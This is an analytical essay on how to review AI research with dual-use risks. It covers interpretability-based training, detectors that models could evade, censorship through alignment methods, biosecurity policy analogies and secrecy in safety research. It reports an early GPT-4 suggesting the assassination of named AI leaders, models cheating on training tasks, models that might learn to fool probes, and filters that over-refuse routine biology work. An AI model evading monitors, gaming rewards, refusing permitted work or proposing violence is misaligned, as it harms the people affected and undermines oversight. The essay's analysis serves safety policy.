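In February 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, that proposed using interpretability to steer training. He complains that developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again, without seeing what the model learns from any particular example.

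His illustration is a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at arithmetic and also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into concepts that can carry labels. For each concept, it calculates

influence = average over the text of a × (f · g),

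where a is how active the concept is, f is the direction that represents it inside the model, and g is the direction in which the example pushes the model's activity. The product f · g is large when the two directions line up. A second language model could then read the labels, follow an instruction such as "stop talking like a pirate", and decide which lessons to keep.

Deleting the pirate part of the push does not work, because the examples still reward pirate speech and the model learns it through some other part of the network. McGrath therefore wants methods that do not "fight backprop" (backpropagation, the algorithm that works out how each number inside a network should change). Such methods make the desired lesson the easiest one to learn. In inoculation prompting, for example, when developers know that their training tasks allow cheating, they tell the model that cheating is fine.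 The model still cheats on those tasks, but it does not learn to ignore its instructions.

McGrath also expects intentional design to let models learn more from each example. That would be a capability gain like those from other interpretability work, but the critics mainly object to something else.

### The hallucination experiment

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler method at Goodfire, meant to reduce hallucinations (false claims) in Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT. The method uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

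1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web to check the claims in Gemma's long answers. The team trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's internal activity.
2. When a probe flagged a claim as false, Gemma had to choose whether to maintain, retract or correct it.
3. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and these scores went into the reward for reinforcement learning.

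The probes that set the reward read a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the Gemma in training could not increase its reward by changing its own internal activity to evade them. It would have had to produce text that caused misleading activity in the frozen copy. Using the probes to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps also cost only about $3,800, whereas Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost about $344,000.

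In Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, Gemma's hallucinations fell by 58%. Of those 58 points, 10 came from Gemma making fewer false claims and 13 from fixing the ones it made. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections while Gemma was writing its answer, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Goodfire's summary of the paper reports that this last step achieved 24.9 points even with an untrained Gemma. Much of the improvement therefore came from monitoring and interrupting the model, which the critics don't object to.

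Gemma made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so it did not achieve this by saying less. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed, so a reviewer looking only for capabilities externalities would have found nothing to worry about.

Most important for the dispute, the reward probes still worked, picking out good corrections equally well whether they read the frozen copy or the trained Gemma. Prasad and colleagues checked this on a single training run and acknowledge that more training might change the result. Other set-ups have failed. In a student project, *How RL Design Determines Whether a Correctness Probe Is Safe*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found that performance collapsed when they added a nearly perfect probe to the reward. McGrath says in the podcast interview that training fails at once if it runs directly through a probe, which gives the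 model detailed information on how to change the probe's reading.

Hallucinations are also easier to check for than most of the faults that safety researchers fear. If Gemma had learned to evade the probes, Gemini could have exposed this by looking up the facts. Nobody can look up whether a model is secretly planning to deceive its developers, so a detector may be the only evidence, and a team that had made the detector unreliable might never find out.

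### The critics' case and the reply

Critics in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, an online discussion, think Goodfire's more ambitious plan fails for a general reason. Choosing among labelled lessons would be safe only if the labels covered everything the model was learning. They do not, so the pressure to misbehave moves into the parts nobody understands.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), an essay by an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends such research. One critic replied that training on a model's internal activity leaves the developer with no deeper layer to check. By contrast, a developer who trains on the model's behaviour can still check its written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the internal activity behind it.

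The same critic expects companies to adopt any useful method unless somebody has proved that it hides faults. For example, he would expect them to use a method that appeared to cure cheating even if no independent detector could confirm that it had. He thinks somebody should have to prove that a method doesn't hide faults before companies adopt it.

The essay's author replies that all training pushes a model towards some imperfect measure of what people want. Developers accept this when they train on behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to forbid training on internal activity before anyone has studied the consequences. If training spoils one kind of probe, another kind may still work. He doubts that interpretability is a reliable test set yet, since he does not trust any existing lie detector. He is more worried about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, because the model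 might then learn representations that no probe can read.

He also distinguishes researching these methods from using them on frontier models, the most advanced ones. He does not know whether using them there would do more good than harm, and wants research to find out. He expects companies to be slow to adopt the methods because changing their training software would be a big nuisance. This is weak protection, since a commenter estimated that he could make the change himself in a few days.

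Goodfire's position is closer to the critics' than the argument suggests. In the interview, McGrath says that nobody should currently use the technique on a frontier training run, and Dan Balsam, the company's chief technology officer, would not currently use it to make a model less deceptive. In his essay, McGrath suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Training needs tools that use little compute, but a company could run a slower, more thorough inspection before release. He admits that the solution is hypothetical and that tools built on the same assumptions may fail together. He made a similar commitment in the discussion under *themanxloiner's shortform*, and a critic who had expected Goodfire to immediately sell the technique to leading companies then supported studying it.

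### Research, deployment or both

A rule against training on a model's internals should cover frontier models but not most research. The harm comes from trusting a detector that such training has spoiled, and nobody has to trust a small model built only for an experiment. Experiments are also the only way to find out which training methods spoil which detectors. For example, the team with the lying model could train it against one detector, then count how many of the remaining lies a second detector still catches.

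For frontier models, the rule should apply before training begins. By release, the company would have spent the money and might have lost the evidence it needed to decide whether the model was safe. An exception could require a detector that was not used in training and had passed such tests on planted faults.

Research carries risk because publishing a method that seems to work makes a company more likely to use it. McGrath says that Goodfire withholds some results for commercial reasons and also so that it can back out if the last step turns out to be dangerous. But secrecy would also keep outsiders from learning that a method spoils detectors, so negative results should be published first.

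A ban on using a model's internal activity in training would need careful wording. According to the defence, a reward model in RLHF is often little more than a probe on a language model's last layer, so a ban taken literally would forbid a method that companies have used for years.

### Alignment methods as tools of censorship

Training on internals is dangerous if it fails without anyone noticing. *Position*, by Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann, is about the harm alignment methods can do when they work. The same method that makes a model refuse to explain bomb-making can make it refuse to discuss a massacre. Ball and Hackemann go through the stages at which developers control what a model tells people.

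| Stage | Use for safety | Use for censorship | Computing power needed | Depth of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the data for pretraining | Removing personal information | Removing historical events | Very high | The model never learns the material |
| Post-training | Teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests | Teaching it to refuse political questions | Moderate to high | Lasting, but others can train it away or get around it |
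| Controls on the running model | Blocking harmful answers | Blocking critical answers | Negligible to moderate | Superficial |

They find examples of censorship at every stage, from training data to deployment. Chinese companies reportedly filter their training data with lists of forbidden keywords. Western companies' models also give censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese, because they were trained on text that the Chinese government had already shaped. For post-training, China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

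Private owners can do the same. After Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's model, Grok began to promote his political views, apparently because of changes to its hidden instructions. Some of the changes also led it to praise Hitler.

These cases show that censors use the methods, but they are weaker evidence of how much alignment researchers have added to censorship. Neither a list of forbidden words nor a hidden instruction requires alignment research. Ball and Hackemann themselves raise the related objection that a government can simply ban a foreign model, as China has done. But a ban is crude and visible to everyone, while better alignment methods could let a government keep a useful chatbot and remove only the answers it dislikes, without users noticing. Alignment researchers probably contribute most to censorship by making control more precise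 and harder to evade.

Research on preventing jailbreaks can do harm without making models more capable. Some people regard jailbreaks as a safeguard for freedom, because citizens of a repressive state can use them to get around a model's restrictions, as they use VPNs to get around internet censorship. A defence that stops every jailbreak would block dissidents as well as people trying to build bombs.

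Ball and Hackemann nevertheless oppose a halt to alignment research, chiefly because badly aligned models already do harm. They add that models without safeguards would be much easier for criminals and terrorists to use. Their remedies mostly target the people who control models. They want developers to disclose how they align their models, at least to independent auditors, and they want tests that reveal suppressed information even when a developer refuses to cooperate. They also want enough competition to give users an alternative. Stopping the research would do little about the keyword lists and would remove the defences against bomb-makers.

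### The bad principal problem

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a more general form of this danger. An AI system's principal is whoever the system is aligned with. If the principal wants to do harm, better alignment makes the system more useful to them and less likely to cause an accident that would hurt them too. The paper's example is a totalitarian government that uses obedient AI for mass surveillance.

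The problem does not arise when the person with bad intentions is only a user. If a company does not want its chatbot to help make weapons, aligning the chatbot more closely with the company makes it more likely to refuse. Aligning it with users could make it more likely to help. Guest and colleagues cite an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. When a tester pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow down AI, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them.

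Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also become its principal by retraining the model to obey them instead of its developer. In 2023 this cost a few hundred dollars for some models. Guest and colleagues therefore recommend protecting the weights of the most powerful models, limiting access to large computing clusters and punishing misuse. A researcher who improves an alignment method cannot take any of these measures alone, or know who will own the systems that use it.

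### Widening the effect criterion

Judging research by its effect on capabilities leaves out all of these harms, even though people care about that effect largely because more capable AI may do more damage. It might seem more consistent to judge research by all the harm that results from it. A reviewer would then estimate the harm in the world with and without the research, and call the work hazardous if it could add substantial harm in any way.

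A criterion that counted every harmful consequence would cover all the important harms, but almost any research could meet it. Every reliable method of making a model obey could help a bad owner, so all successful alignment research would be hazardous. Even work that made a chatbot polite might count. Guest and colleagues suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft did not do more to align its hostile Bing chatbot, because the chatbot's behaviour alerted the public to the problem without doing much harm. A reviewer using this criterion could argue for almost any verdict.

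The criterion would also no longer have a single unit of measurement. Two reviewers who disagree about a capability effect can both state their estimates in months, but they have no common measure for a month of faster progress, a spoiled lie detector and a million people who never learn about a massacre. Classification would also depend on political judgments. Ball and Hackemann count something as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users. They concede that societies disagree about the limits of free speech, and a reviewer could stretch the part about powerful actors to cover a chatbot that recommends its owner's products.

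Asking researchers about every consequence of their work has already produced disappointing answers. Ball and Hackemann cite an analysis of the impact statements that researchers wrote for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2020. Most were superficial and covered benefits more than harms. The International Conference on Machine Learning, which published Ball and Hackemann's paper, lets researchers use a stock sentence if the consequences of their work are well established.

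A better solution is to leave the capability effect as it is and add a few other named harms, each with its own question. Guest and colleagues provide a suitable list of four problems. The relative progress problem, in which alignment work advances capabilities more than safeguards, is close to the capability effect. The bad principal problem covers censorship by a model's owner. The false sense of security problem covers a spoiled detector, since people would trust a model they should not. The dangerous valley problem arises when research makes a system safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else.

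Suppose that releasing a system would benefit its developer by 10 units and society as a whole by 20, while a catastrophe would harm the developer by 100 and society by 2,000. These numbers are invented, but a developer would usually bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected gain from release | Does the developer release it? | Result for society |
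|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −5 | No | 0 |
| 5% | +5 | Yes | −80 |
| 0.5% | +9.5 | Yes | +10 |

Research that cuts a system's chance of causing catastrophe from 15% to 5% makes the system safer, but it makes society worse off if it leads to the system's release. Further research that cuts the chance to 0.5% makes society better off than it was at the start. Guest and colleagues suggest licences that would let a regulator block release at 5%, so the research need not stop.

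A list of named harms gives reviewers something definite to look for. They can ask whether training used the detector that will later evaluate the model, or whether a method mainly helps the owner control what users learn. They may still disagree about the answers, but they will know which harm is in dispute. But the list will miss harms that nobody thought to include. For example, it would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which calls for a rule about containment instead.

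## Using both criteria in one review

Reviewers can use a list of dangerous kinds of work to choose which projects to examine, and then decide separately what should happen to each one. The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* proposed this approach for biology in 2004. It named seven "experiments of concern", including making a vaccine ineffective, making a germ resistant to drugs and making a germ spread more easily. Instead of banning these experiments, it proposed that qualified people weigh the benefits against the dangers before the work began.

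### From the experiments of concern to the 2026 policy

US rules have since changed several times, both in what triggers a review and in what decides the outcome.

| Rule | What triggers a review | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 proposal | The experiment belongs to one of seven classes | Committees weigh benefit against danger |
| 2012 and 2014 policies | The work uses a listed pathogen or toxin and may have a listed effect | The institution and the funder assess risks and benefits |
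| 2017 guidance | The work may create or enhance a pathogen that could cause a pandemic | Government reviewers judge whether the benefits justify the risks |
| 2026 policy | The work might have a listed outcome and serious consequences for society | An independent body judges whether the work meets the definition of banned research |

Under the 2004 proposal, a researcher would state on a form whether her experiment belonged to one of the seven classes. Her institution's biosafety committee would review the experiment and refer doubtful cases to a national committee, and possibly to the director of the National Institutes of Health. About 400 of these local committees already existed to review work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Journals would decide for themselves which papers were too dangerous to print in full.

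The National Academies committee rejected bans on whole areas of research because even the experiments most open to misuse may help doctors detect and treat disease. It also thought only experts looking at each case could judge the danger. Although a paper on making poliovirus artificially sounded alarming, many scientists believed it offered no obvious advantage to a bioterrorist. The committee considered a paper on an engineered mousepox virus riskier, but Australian officials and the journal's editors had both concluded that its information was important for fighting disease.

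The government set up an advisory board that year. Its charter, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, defines dual-use biological research as legitimate work that people may misuse to threaten public health or national security. Much ordinary work on pathogens fits that definition, so the policies of 2012 and 2014 covered only experiments that used one of 15 named agents or toxins and might have one of seven listed effects. Work on an unlisted pathogen needed no review under these policies, whatever the experiment.

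President Trump's Executive Order 14292, signed in May 2025, shifted attention to consequences. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* reports that the order defines dangerous gain-of-function research as altering a pathogen or toxin in a way that "could result in significant societal consequences". The order suspended federal funding for work that might fit the definition. The White House promised new restrictions within a few months, according to Reason (2025), but they took more than a year.

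The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, released in July 2026, bans federal funding for research that meets two conditions. The research must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven listed outcomes, and it must be capable of causing serious harm to society, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. Adapting a strain of influenza to infect rabbits would meet the first condition, because it changes which species the virus can infect. Whether the government could pay for the work would then depend on what might happen if the altered virus escaped or someone misused the findings.

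When work might meet both conditions, the researcher and a committee at her institution assess its risks and benefits and write a plan for changing the experiment so that the dangerous outcome does not occur. A plan for producing the outcome safely is not enough. The work then goes to an independent review body. The policy still involves some balancing, since under a footnote reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm.

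The government calls this a move from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. It dropped the list of pathogens but kept a list of outcomes. Wain-Hobson (2026) points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven categories were already in the 2004 report. One addition is making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to a disease. A footnote also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules.

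Removing the list of pathogens closed a gap, but it gave institutions much more to check. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), an institution that receives federal money for life sciences must now evaluate all its research in the field, including work that nobody had thought risky. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, contrasts the new focus on potential consequences with the limited list of pathogens in earlier rules. A biologist could quickly check whether a pathogen was on the list, but she may need a colleague's advice to judge the possible consequences of altering it.

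SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the vague wording will make the rules less clear. Under the policy, an experiment has the potential for an outcome if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", but two careful experts could still disagree about whether a 1% chance is trivial.

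Delay is also a problem. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept previously flagged projects on hold until the agency had set its own requirements, and Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still describes them as paused. For these researchers, a rule meant to send work to review has so far acted as a ban.

NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines apply to experiments that use a particular method, so they can cover harmless experiments and miss dangerous ones that use other methods. The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend these laboratory safety rules to all biohazards and reduce the paperwork for low-risk research.

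### Where the comparison with AI fails

The outcomes listed in biology are closely related to the harm people fear. A germ that spreads more easily is more dangerous, so a list of outcomes will include much of the worst research. A list of harmful behaviours for AI would include training a model to lie but miss better preference learning, which affects capabilities because it is useful to companies.

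Biological reviewers can also often ignore what other scientists would have done. If an altered virus escapes, its victims are no better off because another laboratory was about to make the same virus. An AI reviewer estimating a capability effect has to compare two dates, and only one of them will ever be observable. (Biologists face a similar problem when they consider whether a publication would help an attacker.)

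The 2026 policy leaves out most of the biology that resembles AI research. Scientists may design a new pathogen on a computer unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The policy applies in full when they propose to make the pathogen. Somebody can then intervene at DNA synthesis, which *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes as the point where a digital sequence becomes a physical molecule. An AI training method never has to pass through a laboratory, so anyone with suitable computers can run the code. Chan and colleagues warn that developers cannot enforce safeguards on a model after releasing its weights.

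Chan and colleagues rate biological AI tools by what the tools can do, how accessible they are and how serious the consequences could be. They give a protein design tool a moderate rating by itself, but a higher one if its user can also order DNA. A reviewer of AI research could likewise rate a lying model higher inside a coding product than on an isolated machine.

American biology policy is enforced mostly through federal grants. Researchers who break the 2026 rules can lose their federal life sciences funding for up to five years, but the government acknowledges that it would need further legal powers to stop all privately funded work. Private companies train the leading AI models, and losing a grant would hardly affect them. AI also has no network like the 400 existing biosafety committees that the 2004 proposal could build on.

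### Three ways to combine the criteria

A review body could stop any project that fails either test, stop only projects that fail both, or screen projects by content to decide which ones need an effect review.

If a project must pass both tests, neither the lying model nor better preference learning could go ahead. This rule suits a reviewer who thinks each test detects a serious danger that the other misses. It will also stop many harmless projects, because a mistaken failure on either test is enough to block one.

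A review that stopped only projects failing both tests would allow the lying model and the preference work. Of the report's opening examples, it would stop only methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system. The biological funding ban also has two conditions, a listed outcome and serious possible consequences. The MIRI draft treaty similarly restricts research that is of a listed kind and would materially advance AI towards superintelligence.

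Screening by content first would send research on a lying model to an effect review, which would probably clear it. Research on better preference learning would pass the content screen, so nobody would review its effect on capabilities.

Suppose a funder receives 200 proposals, of which 10 are harmful. A content screen flags 8 of the harmful ones and 40 of the 190 harmless ones. An effect review stops 75% of the harmful proposals it covers and 20% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, and the example treats the two tests' errors as independent.

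| Procedure | Harmful proposals stopped, on average | Harmless proposals stopped, on average | Effect reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content screen alone | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Effect review alone | 7.5 | 38 | 200 |
| Stop proposals that fail either test | 9.5 | 70 | 152 |
| Run both tests on everything, stop proposals that fail both | 6 | 8 | 200 |
| Screen by content, then review effects | 6 | 8 | 48 |

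If proposals that fail either test are stopped, only 152 need an effect review, because the content screen has already stopped the other 48. Two of the 152 are harmful, and the review misses a quarter of harmful proposals, so it lets 0.5 through on average. It also stops 20% of the 150 harmless ones, or 30, which brings the total number of harmless proposals stopped to 70, including the 40 stopped by the screen.

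Screening first gives the same results as stopping only proposals that fail both tests, but it requires about a quarter as many reviews, so reviewers could spend about four times as long on each proposal. If the extra time let them catch 95% of the harmful proposals they saw, they would stop 7.6 instead of 6. Even if they caught all of them, they would stop only 8, because the other two would not reach them.

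If the funder ran both tests on every proposal, the effect review would identify, on average, 1.5 of the two harmful proposals that passed the content screen. But the rule would forbid the funder from stopping them, which would be hard to defend if one later caused a disaster.

Compared with screening first, stopping proposals that fail either test catches 3.5 more harmful ones and loses 62 more harmless ones. If each harmful proposal does harm H and each harmless one brings a benefit B, the stricter rule is better when

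3.5H > 62B, or H > about 18B.

That may be true when a single mistake could contribute to a catastrophe. Researchers would still have good reason to complain, since about seven of every eight proposals the rule stopped would be harmless.

### Improving the screen

A funder might do better by adding questions about likely uses to the content screen. The X-Risk Sheet already includes a question about whether work advances general goals such as efficiency and helpfulness, which a reviewer can usually answer from the proposal. Suppose these questions flag the two harmful proposals the screen missed, but also 30 more harmless ones. The effect review then covers 80 proposals and stops 7.5 harmful and 14 harmless ones. That is 1.5 more harmful proposals and six more harmless ones than with the original screen, so the change is worthwhile if H is more than 4B, leaving aside the cost of the extra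 reviews.

The funder could also review some unflagged proposals at random. Under the 2026 biology policy, the independent body may audit up to 25% of researchers' declarations that their work is not dangerous. Reviewing a quarter of the 152 unflagged AI proposals would stop, on average, about 0.4 more harmful ones and 7.5 more harmless ones. Random review is therefore a poor way to stop dangerous research directly, but the funder can use it to find out what the screen misses and rewrite the screen.

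The result depends heavily on the assumption that the two tests' mistakes are independent. A harmless-sounding description that gets a proposal past the content screen may also reassure the people reviewing effects. At the extreme, they would stop neither of the two harmful proposals that passed the screen, and rejecting proposals that fail either test would stop 8 harmful proposals instead of 9.5. But if reviewers are especially good at noticing commercially useful methods, they may catch exactly the projects that a list of harmful behaviours leaves out, and screening first would then waste their skill.

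If the effect review covers only capabilities, reviewers could approve a hacking test like the one that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. When the screen flags a project, they need to consider the danger that caused the flag, such as weak containment, as well as the project's effect on capabilities.

AI companies already screen other people's research by content when scientists ask their models for help. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works in biology, using 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a danger. One routine task asked for molecules that would bind to a cobra toxin, as in work on antivenoms. One dangerous task asked for help producing an unnamed protein that could be identified as a toxin only from the attached sequence.

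Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 systems, each combining a model with the software around it. The systems refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the dangerous ones, and nearly all refused routine tasks more often than dangerous ones. Systems that refused more of one kind also refused more of the other (correlation 0.91). Most refusals came from filters that acted before the model could reason about the request. The researchers think the filters were responding to words such as "pathogen" rather than to the biology.

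Their test was deliberately hard on filters, because the experts who wrote the dangerous tasks avoided obvious warning words. A human reviewer reading a full proposal should do better. But the results show how a poor screen would affect the invented example. If it flagged half of the harmful proposals and half of the harmless ones, it would do no better than random selection. The effect reviewers would then see 5 harmful and 95 harmless proposals, and stop 3.75 of the harmful ones and 19 of the harmless ones.

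Wintermute and colleagues also asked models to judge whether tasks were acceptable instead of doing them. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused 14.5–19.6% of the dangerous tasks, up from 13%. The researchers call this result preliminary because the filters still blocked so many requests. Judging also made some models more suspicious of legitimate work, so more thorough review is not automatically more accurate. Not counting the filter's refusals, GPT-5.5 refused 4% of routine tasks when asked to do them and 20% in one set-up where it was asked to judge them.

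### The National Science Foundation's rule

The US National Science Foundation combined both criteria in a one-sentence funding rule. Its 2023 programme on safe learning-enabled systems would not fund proposals whose safety gains came mainly from better scores on ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy on standard tasks. To apply the rule, a reviewer only has to work out how the project is supposed to make a system safer, without forecasting what other developers will do with the result.

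The rule excludes a project that trains a more accurate image classifier and claims a safety benefit because the classifier makes fewer mistakes. It would allow an anomaly detector that leaves accuracy unchanged. This keeps ordinary AI research from using up money meant for safety and prevents the simplest form of safetywashing.

This criterion is less useful for identifying projects with large capability effects, because it excludes work in which better general performance produces safety but allows safety work that also improves general performance. RLHF could pass because it trains a model directly on people's preferences and does not depend on higher accuracy in standard tests. The study of induction heads would pass too, since explaining how a model works does not change its scores. One critic noted that the criterion might also allow work that makes a model more aware of its own situation,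 or interpretability tools that are more useful for capabilities than for safety.

The word "mainly" causes another problem, which the invented models from the discussion of externalities can illustrate. Ordinary models gained one point of safety for every ten points of capability. Starting from model A, with 10 points of safety and 100 of capability, consider three possible results:

| Model | Safety score | Capability score | Safety gain expected from capability | Additional safety gain |
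|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 12 | 120 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 12 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 21 | 150 | 5 | 6 |

Under the NSF rule, model C's makers would not qualify, because the model's safety gain comes entirely from its greater capability. Model D is a borderline case. Model E's makers would qualify because more than half of the model's safety gain comes from something other than capability, even though its capability rose by 50 points. The rule depends on where the safety gain comes from and sets no limit on how much capability may rise with it.

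A funder could fix this by keeping the NSF rule as a test of relevance and adding a limit on measured gains in general capability. Projects above the limit would go to an effect review instead of being rejected automatically, since model E may be worth having. The Future of Life Institute's exception for work done under a coherent plan to reduce existential risk allows more good projects, but the funder has to trust the plan.

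### Sharing within a trusted network

Review can also affect who sees a result. Nate Soares argues in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that interpretability researchers should keep insights private if these could significantly advance capabilities. He would like researchers from different organisations to share such insights freely within a network whose members promise not to use them to advance the frontier of capabilities. Guest and colleagues also advise sharing some alignment research selectively.

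Soares did not think the field had reached that point when he wrote. He wanted it to grow and acknowledged that secrecy would slow it down. But he expected interpretability to produce serious improvements in capability before it became good enough to prevent a disaster, so researchers would need to become more private as the field progressed. He also thought it much more important to stop people from publishing work aimed directly at improving capabilities.

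A network could preserve much of the criticism and collaboration that complete secrecy destroys. One commenter proposed arrangements including confidentiality agreements, a central list of trusted people and security levels for different kinds of information. But a useful network needs many members, and any of them could leak. If each of 100 members had an independent 1% chance of revealing a secret in a given year, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one leak that year. With ten members, the chance would be about 10%. Members who disagree about whether a result is dangerous also face the unilateralist's curse, unless the network decides such cases together.

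Another commenter worried about how secrecy would affect interpretability tools. He would rather have capabilities arrive six months sooner, with everyone easily able to look inside their models and doing so, than have the extra six months without such tools. His comparison depends on the tools being good enough to reveal dangerous faults. If they mostly helped engineers make models faster, giving up the six months would have done very little for safety.

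A network may also change who leads the field. One reply to Soares suggested that the researchers who agree to hold back will be those most worried about alignment, leaving the fastest progress to people who expect more capable systems to be aligned automatically. This problem comes from asking only one side for voluntary restraint, and a review body that governs both kinds of research would reduce it.

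### Safety findings behind closed doors

Companies may also withhold important safety work for commercial gain, which the 2025 essay *On closed-door AI safety research* calls "safety hoarding". A company might want to be known as the only safe supplier, or to have an advantage when regulations become stricter. It might also hide a safety technique that is too expensive to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the company's products lacked it.

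The essay is cautious about how often this happens. Its author is confident that leading companies keep some safety research internal, but thinks that lack of time and the effort of writing papers probably explain most of it. Companies also have good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting the details of a successful attack on an already public model. Some researchers also worry that a model trained on papers about misbehaving AI may learn to misbehave.

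Accounts from inside OpenAI differ on how much of its safety work was published. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of it was not. Leo Gao, who worked there, said that most of the company's research relevant to existential risk was published. Another former employee, Steven Adler, reported pushback against publications that drew attention to such risks. These statements could all be true, since French-Owen was describing a much broader range of work, including protection against hate speech and self-harm.

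An Anthropic researcher told the essay's author in late 2023 that the company had a policy of publishing safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. A second researcher said in 2025 that staff were generally free to publish but weighed a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it. By these accounts, the company estimates effects and decides case by case.

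Google DeepMind adopted a more definite rule. The essay cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former staff said the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad.

An embargo reduces the capability effect most completely when that effect was small to begin with. Suppose that publication would let other companies use a method D months before they would have found it themselves. After a six-month embargo, the effect falls to

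D − 6 months, or zero if D is less than six.

The six-month embargo removes the effect if rivals were two months away from the method, but if they were three years away, publication still brings the method forward by 30 months. In both cases, the embargo keeps outside safety researchers waiting and does not stop the company from using the method in its own models.

If a company says it is withholding a finding because it might accelerate AI, a reviewer can ask whether the company's own capability teams are using it. If they are, secrecy mainly slows competitors. The company may still have a defensible reason, such as fear that a less careful rival would take the lead, but it should have to state that reason and let someone outside the company examine it.

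The essay suggests that independent auditors could see unpublished safety research under confidentiality agreements. It also supports the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. Based on what the companies have published, the agreement does not appear to cover methods for dealing with those threats. A company could therefore tell its rivals that models had learned to evade a test without sharing the remedy.
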